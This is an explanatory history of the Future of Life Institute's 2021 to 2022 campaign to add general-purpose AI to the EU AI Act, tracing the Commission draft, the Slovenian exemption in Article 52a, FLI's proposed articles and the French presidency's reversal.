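# The Future of Life Institute's lobbying to bring general-purpose AI into the EU AI Act

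## The 2021 draft law, the gap in it, and the group that set out to close it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, and many of its duties apply to uses of AI that can harm people's safety or rights, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Unlike the Commission's first draft, the final law also contains rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI that can do many distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products.

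The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, lobbied for the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. Its campaign ran from August 2021, when it filed its first position paper on the draft, to December 2023, when the EU institutions reached a political deal. In its *2022 Annual Report*, FLI credits itself with an "instrumental role" in getting the Act to address systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model. But other groups wanted the same thing, large technology firms fought it, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the politics halfway through the campaign.

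### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal and sends it to the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament, which voters elect directly. Both can amend the text in up to three readings, and it becomes law only if they agree on the same wording, according to the Council's *Ordinary legislative procedure*.

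In practice, negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission usually settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that 86 per cent of proposals passed at first reading in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, when Parliament dealt with the AI Act.

Before the trilogues, the Council and Parliament each have to agree on a position. In the Council, the presidency drafts it, and the presidency passes to a different member state every six months. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) gives an idea of the pace. A working party of national officials met eight times on the AI Act between July and mid-November, and 18 member states sent written comments on the first 29 articles. The result was a partial redraft of seven articles. In Parliament, members called rapporteurs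 steer the bill, and each of the other political groups appoints a "shadow" to negotiate with them.

A lobbyist can therefore approach the Commission while it is still drafting, the government that holds the presidency, and the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs. Schyns (2023) points out in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, that rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, whereas diplomats in the Council do not. Much of the debate over general-purpose AI took place in the Council, which is one reason it is hard to establish who persuaded whom.

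### The April 2021 proposal

The European Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021. Its main legal basis was the EU's power to keep the single market working. The Commission wanted a single set of rules because some member states were already considering AI laws of their own. The stated aim of its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) is to address the risks of "specific uses of AI", which the Commission sorted into four levels of risk.

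The draft banned uses in the highest category, unacceptable risk, including social scoring of citizens by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk uses were legal but had to meet a long list of safety requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and programs that make deepfakes, were subject to disclosure rules so that people would know they were dealing with a machine or looking at a fabricated image. Everything else was minimal risk and faced no new obligations. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, gives video games and spam filters as examples and puts the vast majority of AI systems in this lowest category.

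Most of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) dealt with the high-risk level. A system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. It could be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, as with software for robot-assisted surgery. Or it could appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. The list included grading exams, ranking job applicants, setting credit scores and estimating whether a suspect would reoffend.

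The company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name, the "provider" in the language of the draft, then had to meet the following requirements before putting it on the market:

- Risk management (Article 9). The provider had to identify the known and foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as possible, test the system, and keep doing this for as long as the system was in use.
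- Data governance (Article 10). Training and testing data had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, with statistical properties that suited the people on whom the system would be used.
- Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12). The provider had to write technical documentation from which an authority could judge compliance, and build the system so that it recorded its own operation.
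- Information for users (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). The people in charge of the system had to be able to understand its limits, resist the temptation to trust it blindly, override its output and stop it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The provider had to reach an appropriate level of all three, state the accuracy figures in the instructions, and protect the system against errors and against deliberate attacks, such as tampering with its training data or feeding it inputs designed to make it fail.

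The provider confirmed all this in a conformity assessment, a check that it could in many cases carry out itself.

Nearly all of these duties referred back to the system's "intended purpose". Article 3 defined this as the use for which the provider intends the system, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The intended purpose determined whether a system was high-risk and, if so, how much its provider had to do. Under Article 9, for instance, testing did not need to go beyond what that purpose required. This approach makes sense for Article 15's requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which means little until someone has settled what the system is supposed to be accurate at. It has limits, though, because the same article's protection against poisoned training data is worth having whatever the product is for.

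*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) explains that the concept comes from product safety law. (FLI's 2022 staff list includes Claire Boine as a policy researcher, so the paper is not independent of the campaign.) The paper gives the example of geotextile, a permeable fabric that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer has to meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams. This works because the manufacturer knows which use it is selling the fabric for.

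### Systems with no fixed purpose

By 2021 some of the most capable AI systems were products whose makers did not know what customers would do with them. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, trace how this came about. Older machine learning needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task, and the result could be very narrow. One model that was good at finding brain tumours in scans from one medical centre did much worse on similar scans from another. In the 2010s researchers increasingly used transfer learning, training a large model on one task and then adjusting it for others. Around 2020 developers took this much further by training models on enormous amounts of varied data with no particular application in mind.

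GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, was the standard example when the Commission published its draft. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. To do this well across millions of documents, a model has to pick up grammar, facts, styles and some ability to reason, and the same model can then translate, summarise, answer questions or write code. Another company could use it by giving it written instructions, or could train it a little more on its own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Either way, the second company did not need to repeat the expensive pre-training or even see the training data.

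Developers also keep finding abilities in these models that they did not plan. Boine and Rolnick mention that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, can play chess poorly, probably because its training text happened to include descriptions of games. They also cite an experiment in which researchers got a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. This case is more awkward for the draft law because nobody had built the model to estimate that risk, yet Annex III covers such estimates when law enforcement authorities make them.

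The terms for these systems changed as the bill progressed. Researchers introduced "foundation model" in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and Parliament adopted the term in 2023. The Council used "general-purpose AI system" from November 2021 onwards. That term describes what a system can do, regardless of how it was made. Boine and Rolnick define it as a system that can accomplish a range of distinct tasks, possibly including some its developer never meant to train it for. The final Act speaks mainly of "general-purpose AI models". A model is the trained core and a system is the product built around it, so GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Gstrein and colleagues note that the final text no longer treats foundation models as a separate category. None of these terms requires human-level intelligence, although some computer scientists,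 including Stuart Russell, had earlier used "general-purpose AI" in roughly that sense.

### Why the draft missed them

Suppose a small software firm in 2021 builds a tool on top of GPT-3 that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The tool's intended purpose is recruitment, which is listed in Annex III, and the firm sells it under its own name. The firm is therefore the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet every requirement listed above. OpenAI supplied the model that reads and ranks the CVs, but it has never advertised GPT-3 as a recruitment tool. GPT-3 has no intended purpose in the sense of Article 3 and isn't listed in Annex III, so OpenAI has no high-risk duties.

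GPT-3 was plainly an "AI system" as the draft defined one, but it did not meet the conditions for any serious obligation. The draft required providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, but only if their systems were already high-risk. The Commission could not have fixed this later by adding GPT-3 to the high-risk list in Annex III, because Article 7 allowed it to add only systems intended for use in one of the eight areas the list already covered.

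The Commission does not seem to have regarded this as an oversight. Minutes of Council meetings, which Schyns obtained through freedom of information requests, record that the Commission initially saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal similarly argues that the law is proportionate because it imposes burdens only where a system is likely to pose high risks. On this view, a language model that helps someone write a birthday poem threatens nobody's rights, and the law should target the recruitment firm because it chose the sensitive use and knows the setting.

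This argument has some merit, and versions of it would return many times in the following two years. But the recruitment firm may be unable to do what the law requires. It would need access to OpenAI's data to show that the training data were representative, and details of a model it did not make to write the technical documentation. Some of the duties also apply to the design stage, which ended before the firm became involved. Boine and Rolnick expected one of three results: users would ignore the rules, keep general-purpose systems out of high-risk settings altogether, or try to comply and face costs that few could bear. Many of the users they had in mind were schools, courts and emergency services, which do not have machine-learning engineers to spare.

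Their argument also complicates the case for regulating the developers. If OpenAI does not know whether a customer will use GPT-3 for hiring in Finland or for triage in Portugal, it cannot make sure that the data suit the people concerned. Simply declaring all general-purpose systems high-risk would have given their developers requirements they could not fully meet. Any workable amendment would have to divide the duties between the developer and the downstream company, or write new ones.

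Boine and Rolnick also identify harms that no list of sensitive uses would address. A chatbot can invent an accusation against a real person during a casual conversation, and a model that writes good code may also write good malware. These dangers come from the model's capabilities, so they would exist even if every downstream company fully complied with the law.

Boine and Rolnick think the Commission missed this because of path dependence. The Commission had set out its approach in a White Paper in February 2020, when the public debate was about biased scoring software such as COMPAS, and kept to it in the 2021 draft. GPT-3 came out four months after the White Paper. The dates fit this explanation, but the minutes suggest that by the time the Council was discussing the gap, it was partly a choice that the Commission was defending.

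### The Future of Life Institute

FLI, which dates its founding to 2014, describes its mission as steering transformative technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". It counts nuclear war and advanced AI among those risks, and its interest in AI had little to do with uses such as recruitment software. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark, and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre. In AI policy it was best known for the Asilomar principles, an early set of guidelines for AI development. It also had some standing with governments, having worked with France and Finland to champion the AI recommendations in the UN Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation.

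A few wealthy people in technology funded the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Elon Musk gave 10 million dollars in 2015 for a programme of research grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been both a donor and a board member. The most important gift for the European campaign came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI calls it "large and unconditional", without giving a figure, and treats part of it as an endowment. With this money, FLI could spend 4.4 million dollars in 2022 while taking in about 10,000, and could run a campaign of several years without having to raise money for it.

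FLI spent 10 per cent of that 4.4 million, roughly 440,000 dollars, on EU advocacy, twice the share it spent on advocacy in the United States. The figure covers only personnel costs and leaves out whatever FLI spent on events, travel or publicity in Europe. It would pay for a handful of people. Large technology companies had far more to spend, and FLI was not among the ten organisations that Schyns found had met most often with members of Parliament about AI by January 2023.

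FLI opened a Brussels office in 2021. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who had served in Iraq, ran its European policy work and later became director of policy for the organisation. Risto Uuk led the research on EU policy. He had previously researched trustworthy AI for the Commission and supported work on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists researchers on extreme risks. FLI gave its small European team two priorities, the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons, so the team did not work only on the AI Act.

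The team also ran a website with the text of the draft law, analyses and news of the negotiations, and sent out a newsletter every two weeks. By the time of its report on 2022, FLI counted more than 250,000 unique visitors to the site and nearly 14,000 newsletter subscribers. The draft was hard to follow because it changed with every presidency, so people who worked on the AI Act had a practical reason to read what FLI published, though neither the site nor the newsletter was lobbying in the narrow sense.

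The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had approached the Commission before there was a draft. According to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, FLI submitted comments on the 2020 White Paper and published an open letter from some of Europe's leading AI researchers. The April 2021 draft still placed no obligations on general-purpose systems, and FLI turned to the Council and Parliament to have them added.

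## The first position paper and the Council's first answer, August 2021 to early 2022

The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021, three and a half months after the Commission's draft. Mark Brakel submitted it to the Commission's public consultation. The paper covered the whole bill, and most of its ten recommendations had little to do with general-purpose AI.

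### What FLI asked for

According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a reader's commentary on the paper, FLI grouped its advice under three aims: accounting for AI's full and future risks, better protecting fundamental rights, and boosting innovation in Europe. The paper mentioned GPT-3 under the first aim.

As evidence, FLI cited GPT-3's bias against Muslims. The model often produced sentences that linked them with shootings, bombs, murder and violence. The draft law dealt with bias mainly through its rules on training data, but those applied only to high-risk systems, and GPT-3 was not one. A firm that built an ordinary chatbot on GPT-3 could therefore pass the bias on to its customers, and neither the firm nor OpenAI would have had to check for it. Because the Commission had set out to protect fundamental rights, which include freedom from religious discrimination, FLI could make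 this case without appealing to the extreme risks that had first drawn it to AI.

FLI wrote that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", as quoted in a reader's notes headed *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*. It wanted the law to require a "complete risk assessment" of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, instead of sorting systems by "a limited set of stated intended purposes". *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021) gave the example of a program used in schools, which the draft would regulate when it assessed students' performance but not when it made biased recommendations in educational materials.

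This would have changed the basic logic of the draft, which rested on intended purpose. But FLI's sentence does not specify whether OpenAI or the recruitment firm would carry out the assessment, which of the high-risk requirements would follow from a bad result, or who would check the work. The *Literature note* similarly complains that the paper needed to describe its proposed assessment in more detail.

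The second reader also doubted that "complete" was achievable for a system with no fixed purpose, and gave the example of DALL-E, an OpenAI model that makes pictures from written descriptions and can imitate a well-known artist closely enough to raise copyright problems. On this view, the number of possible misuses is infinite. This is a good objection to the word "complete" but a weaker one to a duty to look for foreseeable misuse, since it is not hard to foresee that a picture generator could copy living artists. FLI softened its wording in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, published in March 2022. It proposed that developers be required to try to foresee misuse, and accepted that they would not foresee all of it.

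### Harm to society, and the other recommendations

FLI also argued that an AI application can harm a society while doing negligible harm to any one person in it. Its example was the micro-targeting of voters. An advert tailored to one person's profile barely harms that person, but millions of such adverts might change the result of an election.

This is a particular problem for European law. Smuha (2021) explains in *Beyond the individual* that the EU deals with harm from AI mainly by letting individuals bring challenges, and they have to show that someone infringed one of their rights or did them demonstrable harm. If each person's share of the harm is too small to notice, nobody has much of a case. FLI wanted providers to consider the social impact of their systems, though the *Literature note* found little in the paper on how they should do it. The idea of harm to society as a whole returned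 in the final law's rules on systemic risk.

FLI also recommended a ban on manipulation that harms fundamental rights or seriously distorts people's decisions, a right for people affected by AI to take legal action, and EU whistleblower protection for developers who raise concerns. AI systems doing the work of doctors, lawyers or financial advisers in high-risk settings would have to follow those professions' standards. To help innovation, FLI proposed a single European "sandbox", where firms could try out new services without fear of penalties, and suggested opening it to small firms from outside the EU.

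FLI also wanted the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a committee of national regulators that the draft would set up, to be able to change the Act "on its own and without restrictions", with help from a group of experts. Its reason was that AI was moving faster than EU legislation. The *Literature note* considered this too much power for the Board. By March 2022 FLI was asking for a much more limited role, in which the Board would monitor general-purpose systems and give opinions on the high-risk list.

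### The argument in Wired

FLI also argued in *Wired* in 2021 that leaving general AI systems out of the Act would "allow increasingly transformative technologies to evade regulatory scrutiny", as Jones (2022) recalled in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*. Unlike the argument about GPT-3's bias, this one depended on what such systems would become, and a reader in 2021 could reasonably have found it speculative. It became much easier to believe after ChatGPT was released a little over a year later.

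In 2021, general-purpose AI was one of several concerns for FLI. When Eryk told subscribers that September about a *Wired* article that mentioned FLI's work, he singled out manipulation as the priority, where FLI wanted a lower threshold that would cover addictive advertising technology. His summary of the position paper also began with manipulation and did not use the term "general-purpose AI". In May 2022, Jones wrote that FLI had advocated including general-purpose systems since the first draft. His claim is fair in substance, because a risk assessment of all intended uses and foreseeable misuses would have covered GPT-3. But FLI only put general-purpose AI at the top of its list in March 2022, after the Council had proposed to exclude these systems from the law.

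### The Slovenian presidency's Article 52a

On 29 November 2021, in the Council of the European Union's first compromise text, the Slovenian presidency proposed adding a separate title on general-purpose AI to the bill. The title contained a single new article, Article 52a.

Under Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. Responsibility would fall on whoever gave it a purpose that the Act regulated. A company would become the provider if it sold the system under its own name for such a purpose, or if it built the system, modified or not, into a product with such a purpose. The same rules would apply to open-source systems, which developers release for others to use and adapt.

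For the CV-ranking tool built on GPT-3, this left the duties on the small recruitment firm, as in the Commission's draft. Article 52a also applied to customers who built nothing. An employer who pasted applications into GPT-3 and asked for a ranking would be using it for a regulated purpose, and would therefore count as a provider, responsible for risk management and technical documentation. Ordinary users of a high-risk system had lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring how the system worked.

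The Slovenian presidency described these changes as a clarification, but they explicitly exempted general-purpose systems, which the Commission's draft had not mentioned. The presidency's summary stated that putting such a system on the market or using it "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Recital 70a, an introductory paragraph accompanying the new article, gave the legal reason: such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

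The Council's text may even have widened the gap. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act*, note that the high-risk list depended on intended use but the outright prohibitions did not, so it was unclear what followed from declaring that a system had no intended purpose. Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, read the text as taking all general-purpose systems out of the Act's scope. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reads the exclusion slightly more narrowly, as ending once someone combines the system with a high-risk application. On either reading, the developer had nothing to do before that point and very little after it. Recital 70a did call for developers to cooperate "as appropriate" with the firms that used their systems, but recitals only explain a law's articles and do not create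 duties, and Article 52a contained no duty to cooperate.

### Who should carry the burden

The presidency's reason was that a general-purpose system might become part of another system while its own provider had little or no influence over whether that other system complied. It gave this reason in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report dated a week before the compromise text.

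Kazim and colleagues welcomed the exemption on related grounds, arguing that harm to people is hard to assess without considering how a system is used. Article 52a also had practical advantages. Every high-risk product would still have a company responsible for it, and regulators would know which one. Researchers who published a model for others to build on would not have to anticipate every use others might find for it. Malgieri and Tiani accepted that the Council's changes could bring more clarity and lighter burdens for developers, but feared gaps in protection and fewer duties at the design stage.

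The burden shifted to the customers, many of them small firms, which the member states had said they wanted to spare. At an informal meeting on 15 October 2021, ministers had asked for a law that did not weigh too heavily on small businesses and start-ups. The Council of the European Union's progress report records a related worry, that large companies might absorb the costs of compliance while smaller ones lacked the resources. It also describes the requirement for complete and error-free data as "almost impossible to meet in most scenarios". The presidency was referring to AI providers in general, and the requirement is even harder to meet for a firm that has never seen the training data.

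In its March 2022 recommendations, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) objected that European companies using mainly American systems would be "unable to understand the full risks involved", and that the original developers were best placed to assess them. It also returned to GPT-3's bias against Muslims. A flaw of that kind could appear in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots at the same time, and small firms would discover it only by experimenting. It would be cheaper for the original developer to fix it once than for hundreds of companies to find it separately. The companies' nationality has no bearing on the safety argument, but it was sensible to raise it with European governments.

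FLI borrowed an argument from ALLAI, an organisation focused on responsible AI, that even with a helpful developer, the customer is in a "fully dependent position" and has no proper means of redress when the system causes damage. This answers the possible objection that customers who need documentation to comply can buy from a developer who supplies it. A small firm also can't put much pressure on OpenAI. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) also reported ALLAI's warning that excluding general-purpose systems could stifle innovation, a familiar argument against regulation that was used here to support it.

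Each side was right about some of the duties, since only the recruitment firm can decide who will oversee the tool and what they should do when it goes wrong, while only OpenAI can document how it trained the model or protect the training data against tampering. Article 52a assigned the whole list to the recruitment firm, as though every duty depended on the final use. Even Kazim and colleagues, who had welcomed the exemption, thought that general-purpose systems should be monitored throughout their life and might be the right place to regulate, because so many other AI systems derive from them. FLI's position paper had not divided up the duties either. FLI first made a real attempt to do so in the draft articles it published in March 2022.

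### A term to amend

The Slovenian text did move towards FLI on some other points. It dropped the requirement to show that a manipulative system was intended to distort behaviour, and it extended protection to people made vulnerable by their social or economic situation. FLI deserves little of the credit for these changes, since Malgieri and Tiani note that many commentators had called the Commission's version too soft on companies that manipulate consumers. The presidency also tasked the AI Board with advising on changes to the high-risk list, a much weaker role than rewriting the Act.

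The text went against FLI on general-purpose AI, but it also put the term into the draft law for the first time. The only definition, in recital 70a, was rather loose. It described systems able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation and question answering. A program that only transcribed speech could arguably have qualified for the exemption, and Kazim and colleagues thought the makers of deepfake generators might qualify too.

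Still, people who wanted a different rule now had wording to work with. FLI's definition of March 2022 repeats the recital's list of functions almost word for word, adding that such a system can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". The presidency's progress report listed the division of responsibility between developers, sellers and users among the issues that needed more work. France took over the presidency in January 2022 and moved the new article earlier in the bill, to Article 4a. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a French compromise text on a later chapter, describes the article as still under review.

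## FLI's draft articles and the French presidency's reversal, March to June 2022

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its March 2022 recommendations with legal text on general-purpose AI that a government or a member of Parliament could copy into the bill. The text consisted of a definition for Article 3 and three new articles, 4a to 4c. FLI repeated it word for word in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, which Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) dates to 1 May. On 13 May the French presidency of the Council proposed to delete the Slovenian exemption and put duties on the developers.

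### The draft articles

FLI's definition covered AI systems that can perform "generally applicable functions", such as translation or image recognition, and can have several intended and unintended purposes. FLI explained that a program that only recognises skin cancer in images has one intended purpose, and one that also spots potholes has two. A general-purpose system can have many more, along with uses nobody intended. FLI wanted the Act to cover such systems "by default", because software can spread to a new field much faster than the EU can pass a law. It noted that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of Parliament, had already suggested something similar in a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee.

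FLI did not specify how many tasks a system must perform to count as general-purpose. Its May paper's list of influential general-purpose systems includes GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, but also AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays a single video game. The Slovenian recital was equally vague, but a broad definition there only exempted more systems, whereas in FLI's version it would have imposed obligations on more developers.

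Article 4a would have required developers to comply in full with Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and with the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to users and others in the supply chain, check regularly for new risks, and register their systems in the EU's public database.

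FLI used the phrase "to the fullest extent possible" because a developer who does not know a model's final use cannot fully meet these requirements. OpenAI, for example, could still describe its training data and look for obvious gaps. But FLI did not say who would decide what was possible, so a developer that wanted to do little could have argued that little was possible. It is also a bit odd that FLI made Article 15 the one unconditional requirement, since its rule on accuracy depends on the task.

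The regular checks for new risks are easier to justify. GPT-3 could unexpectedly write simple computer programs and, once it was large enough, do calculations. An inspection before sale would miss an ability that customers discover a year later. FLI therefore asked developers to include risks that came to light "when investigating novel use cases".

FLI's main argument for regulating the developer was the one it had made about GPT-3's bias against Muslims, that one flaw could spread to many products. It wrote that a single language model could be the foundation for several hundred applications, which gave them all "a single failure mode". The May paper added cases in which general-purpose systems had produced extremist content or revealed personal data. If a model has memorised someone's private details from its training text, any product built on it may disclose them, and the companies selling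 those products have no obvious way of finding out beforehand. The argument is weaker for harms that depend on the setting. A summary that leaves out a detail may be harmless in a newsletter but dangerous in a hospital, and the developer can't fix that in the model itself.

Article 4b would have required an outside check before sale. A notified body, an independent organisation accredited by a member state, would examine the developer's technical documentation and quality management system (its internal procedures for designing, testing and controlling its products). If the AI system passed, the developer would sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking used on other regulated products in Europe.

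This was FLI's most demanding proposal. The Commission's draft allowed companies that made recruitment software to assess their own products, so FLI was asking for a stricter check on GPT-3 than on a hiring tool built with it. It argued that one assessment of the underlying system would mean less work for the hundreds of companies building on it. It also claimed that outside assessment would "guarantee" that the systems were accurate, robust and able to withstand cyberattacks, but an inspection of documents and procedures can't guarantee that. The drafting also left a gap, because developers would sign the declaration under Article 4b once they had demonstrated compliance with the high-risk requirements, while Article 4a only obliged them to meet most of those requirements as far as they could.

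Article 4c dealt with who counts as the provider. Under Article 28 of the Commission's draft, a company became the provider if it put its own name on a high-risk system, changed the system's purpose or modified it substantially. In the last two cases, the original provider stopped being the provider. Under FLI's version, a company in any of the three situations would become "one of the providers", because FLI wanted the original builder and the firms adapting its system to be responsible at the same time.

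FLI wanted the developer of a general-purpose model to remain the provider when a customer adapted it, but the wording of Article 4c did not quite achieve this. Its second sentence made the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply". A lawyer for OpenAI could have read that as releasing the company whenever a customer adapted GPT-3.

### The CV-screening tool

The small firm that builds a CV-screening tool on GPT-3 might fine-tune the model on a few thousand old job applications and sell the tool to employers under its own name.

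Under the Commission's draft, the firm has to prove that the whole system complies, while OpenAI does not have to prove anything or answer any questions. Mozilla (2022) reads Article 28 as giving all of the provider's responsibilities to any company that fine-tunes a general-purpose system or adapts it to a specific purpose. The firm can describe its few thousand applications, test the quality of the rankings, and tell recruiters when to overrule them, but it cannot vouch for OpenAI's training data.

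Article 52a, the Slovenian exemption, left the firm with the same list of duties and explicitly gave OpenAI none. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, innovation and society at Newcastle University, assessed the exemption in *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), an expert opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She approved of one part, which gave the duties to anyone who used a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, apparently even without modifying it substantially.

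Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022) quotes her objection that the downstream company "almost certainly lacks mandatory access" to the training and testing data. The company could compel the supplier to make changes only if its contract gave it that right, which she thought highly unlikely. Article 52a exempted large suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although they control the data and models and have the resources to test them.

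FLI's draft articles would have required OpenAI, before selling GPT-3 in the EU, to show a notified body how it had protected the model against attacks and documented the training data as far as possible. OpenAI would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse. Recruitment is an obvious use for a model that can read and summarise text, so OpenAI could hardly have claimed that a hiring tool was unforeseeable. It would therefore have had some duty to check whether GPT-3 marked down applicants with Muslim names before a customer or a rejected applicant encountered the problem.

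Under FLI's articles, the recruitment firm would still be a provider, because it sells a high-risk product under its own name. It would keep all its obligations, including proving that its rankings were accurate enough for the jobs in question, that its own examples were suitable, and that recruiters could override the tool. But it would start from a certified model that came with instructions and safety information from its developer.

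That would be useful, but it only partly answers Edwards's objection. The firm would have no right to see the training data or to make OpenAI fix a fault. FLI promised "lower regulatory burdens" for companies like this one, but it did not add a clause letting the firm rely on OpenAI's certificate in its own assessment, so any reduction would depend on how generously regulators read the law. FLI also did not estimate what the outside assessment would cost or how much of that cost developers would pass on to customers.

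FLI took much of its case for small firms from the Dutch group ALLAI. ALLAI had warned that if small European companies could not make these systems comply, they might lose access to the best ones, and Europe could fall behind the United States and China. It also expected the exemption to concentrate innovation among the developers. If the recruitment firm decides the legal risk is too high and gives up, OpenAI can still sell its own hiring tool and already has the information it needs to comply.

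### Taking the case to Parliament

FLI first appeared at the European Parliament on 21 March 2022, when its president, Max Tegmark, spoke by video link at a hearing on the AI Act. He told members that the draft was not "future proof", according to the *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). He thought the main remedy was to make general-purpose systems comply with Article 15. He also warned that exempting these systems would shift liability from their American or Chinese owners to the European companies using them.

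Tegmark's request was more modest than the draft articles. Jones does not report him asking for a notified body or the other high-risk requirements. Bringing a single demand to a short hearing was probably sensible, but anyone who had heard only Tegmark could have thought that a rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity would satisfy FLI.

Several other experts at the hearing took a similar view. Catelijne Muller, the president of ALLAI, compared general-purpose AI with chemicals, arguing that a manufacturer is responsible for a chemical even though it may not know what a buyer will do with it. This was a useful reply to the Slovenian presidency, which had treated the lack of an intended purpose as a reason to impose no duties. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, objected that the Act assumed one AI system with one type of risk and one user.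 The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that many AI researchers found the exemption "puzzling", and that it made sense to assess accuracy and fairness at the large vendor rather than at many smaller European firms.

Jones says the panel broadly agreed, including Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. Chander, however, wanted organisations that deploy high-risk AI to publish an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights before each use. That is compatible with regulating developers, but it would give deployers more work, whereas FLI wanted them to have less.

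Jones was writing for FLI's own supporters, but there is a second account of the hearing. AAL Europe's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act not futureproof, experts warn MEPs* summarises a report by Science Business, a news service on research policy. In it, too, the experts warn that the Act was not future-proof because it left out "powerful new AI systems that can be turned into multiple different tasks".

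Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two rapporteurs steering the bill through Parliament, said at the hearing that the Act should be "truly horizontal", with "as few exclusions as possible". Jones took this as apparent support, but Tudorache was speaking generally and took no position on who should be responsible for GPT-3. He and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, published their draft report a month later, on 20 April.

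That spring FLI and Edwards also held a workshop on general-purpose AI for parliamentary assistants. Risto Uuk explained what these systems were and why the EU should regulate them, and presented FLI's proposals. Assistants do much of the work on amendments. One told Schyns that good lobbyists find it "more productive to meet with the assistant", because assistants and political advisers do the drafting. Assistants do not have to declare these meetings, so much of the lobbying in Parliament is missing from the public record.

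The workshop was well timed. Jones places it just before the French proposal of May, and members had until June to file their amendments. He does not say how many assistants attended or whom they worked for, so it is hard to tell what the workshop achieved.

On 30 May 2022 the news site Euractiv published *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, by Uuk and Kris Shrishak, a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They began with a large language model that Meta had just released to researchers. They wrote that Meta admitted the model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes, yet the planned law would leave its users responsible for making it safe. This was a fair description of the Slovenian text, but by then France had been proposing to replace it for more than two weeks.

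Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI* (2022) reproduces their main demand, which was for the law to treat developers as providers and the companies applying their systems as "exactly that: users". They complained that the report from Parliament's two leading committees had not clarified this either. Taken literally, the demand went well beyond Article 4c, under which the recruitment firm would have shared the role of provider with OpenAI. As a user, the firm would have had only the lighter duties, and OpenAI would have had to answer for a hiring product it had neither designed nor sold, so FLI's position in its draft articles was better than the one in the newspaper.

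### The French text

The French presidency set out its new rules in the Council of the European Union's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May. It deleted Article 52a and put a new title on general-purpose AI near the start of the bill. The new articles had the same numbers as FLI's, 4a to 4c, but this is weak evidence that France got its ideas from FLI, since it was already planning to move the Slovenian article to 4a.

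France gave its reasons in the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2022). It wanted a better balance between the providers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems that might use them, with a "fair distribution of responsibilities" and a level playing field along the chain. FLI and ALLAI had made similar arguments. France did not mention extreme risks or future systems.

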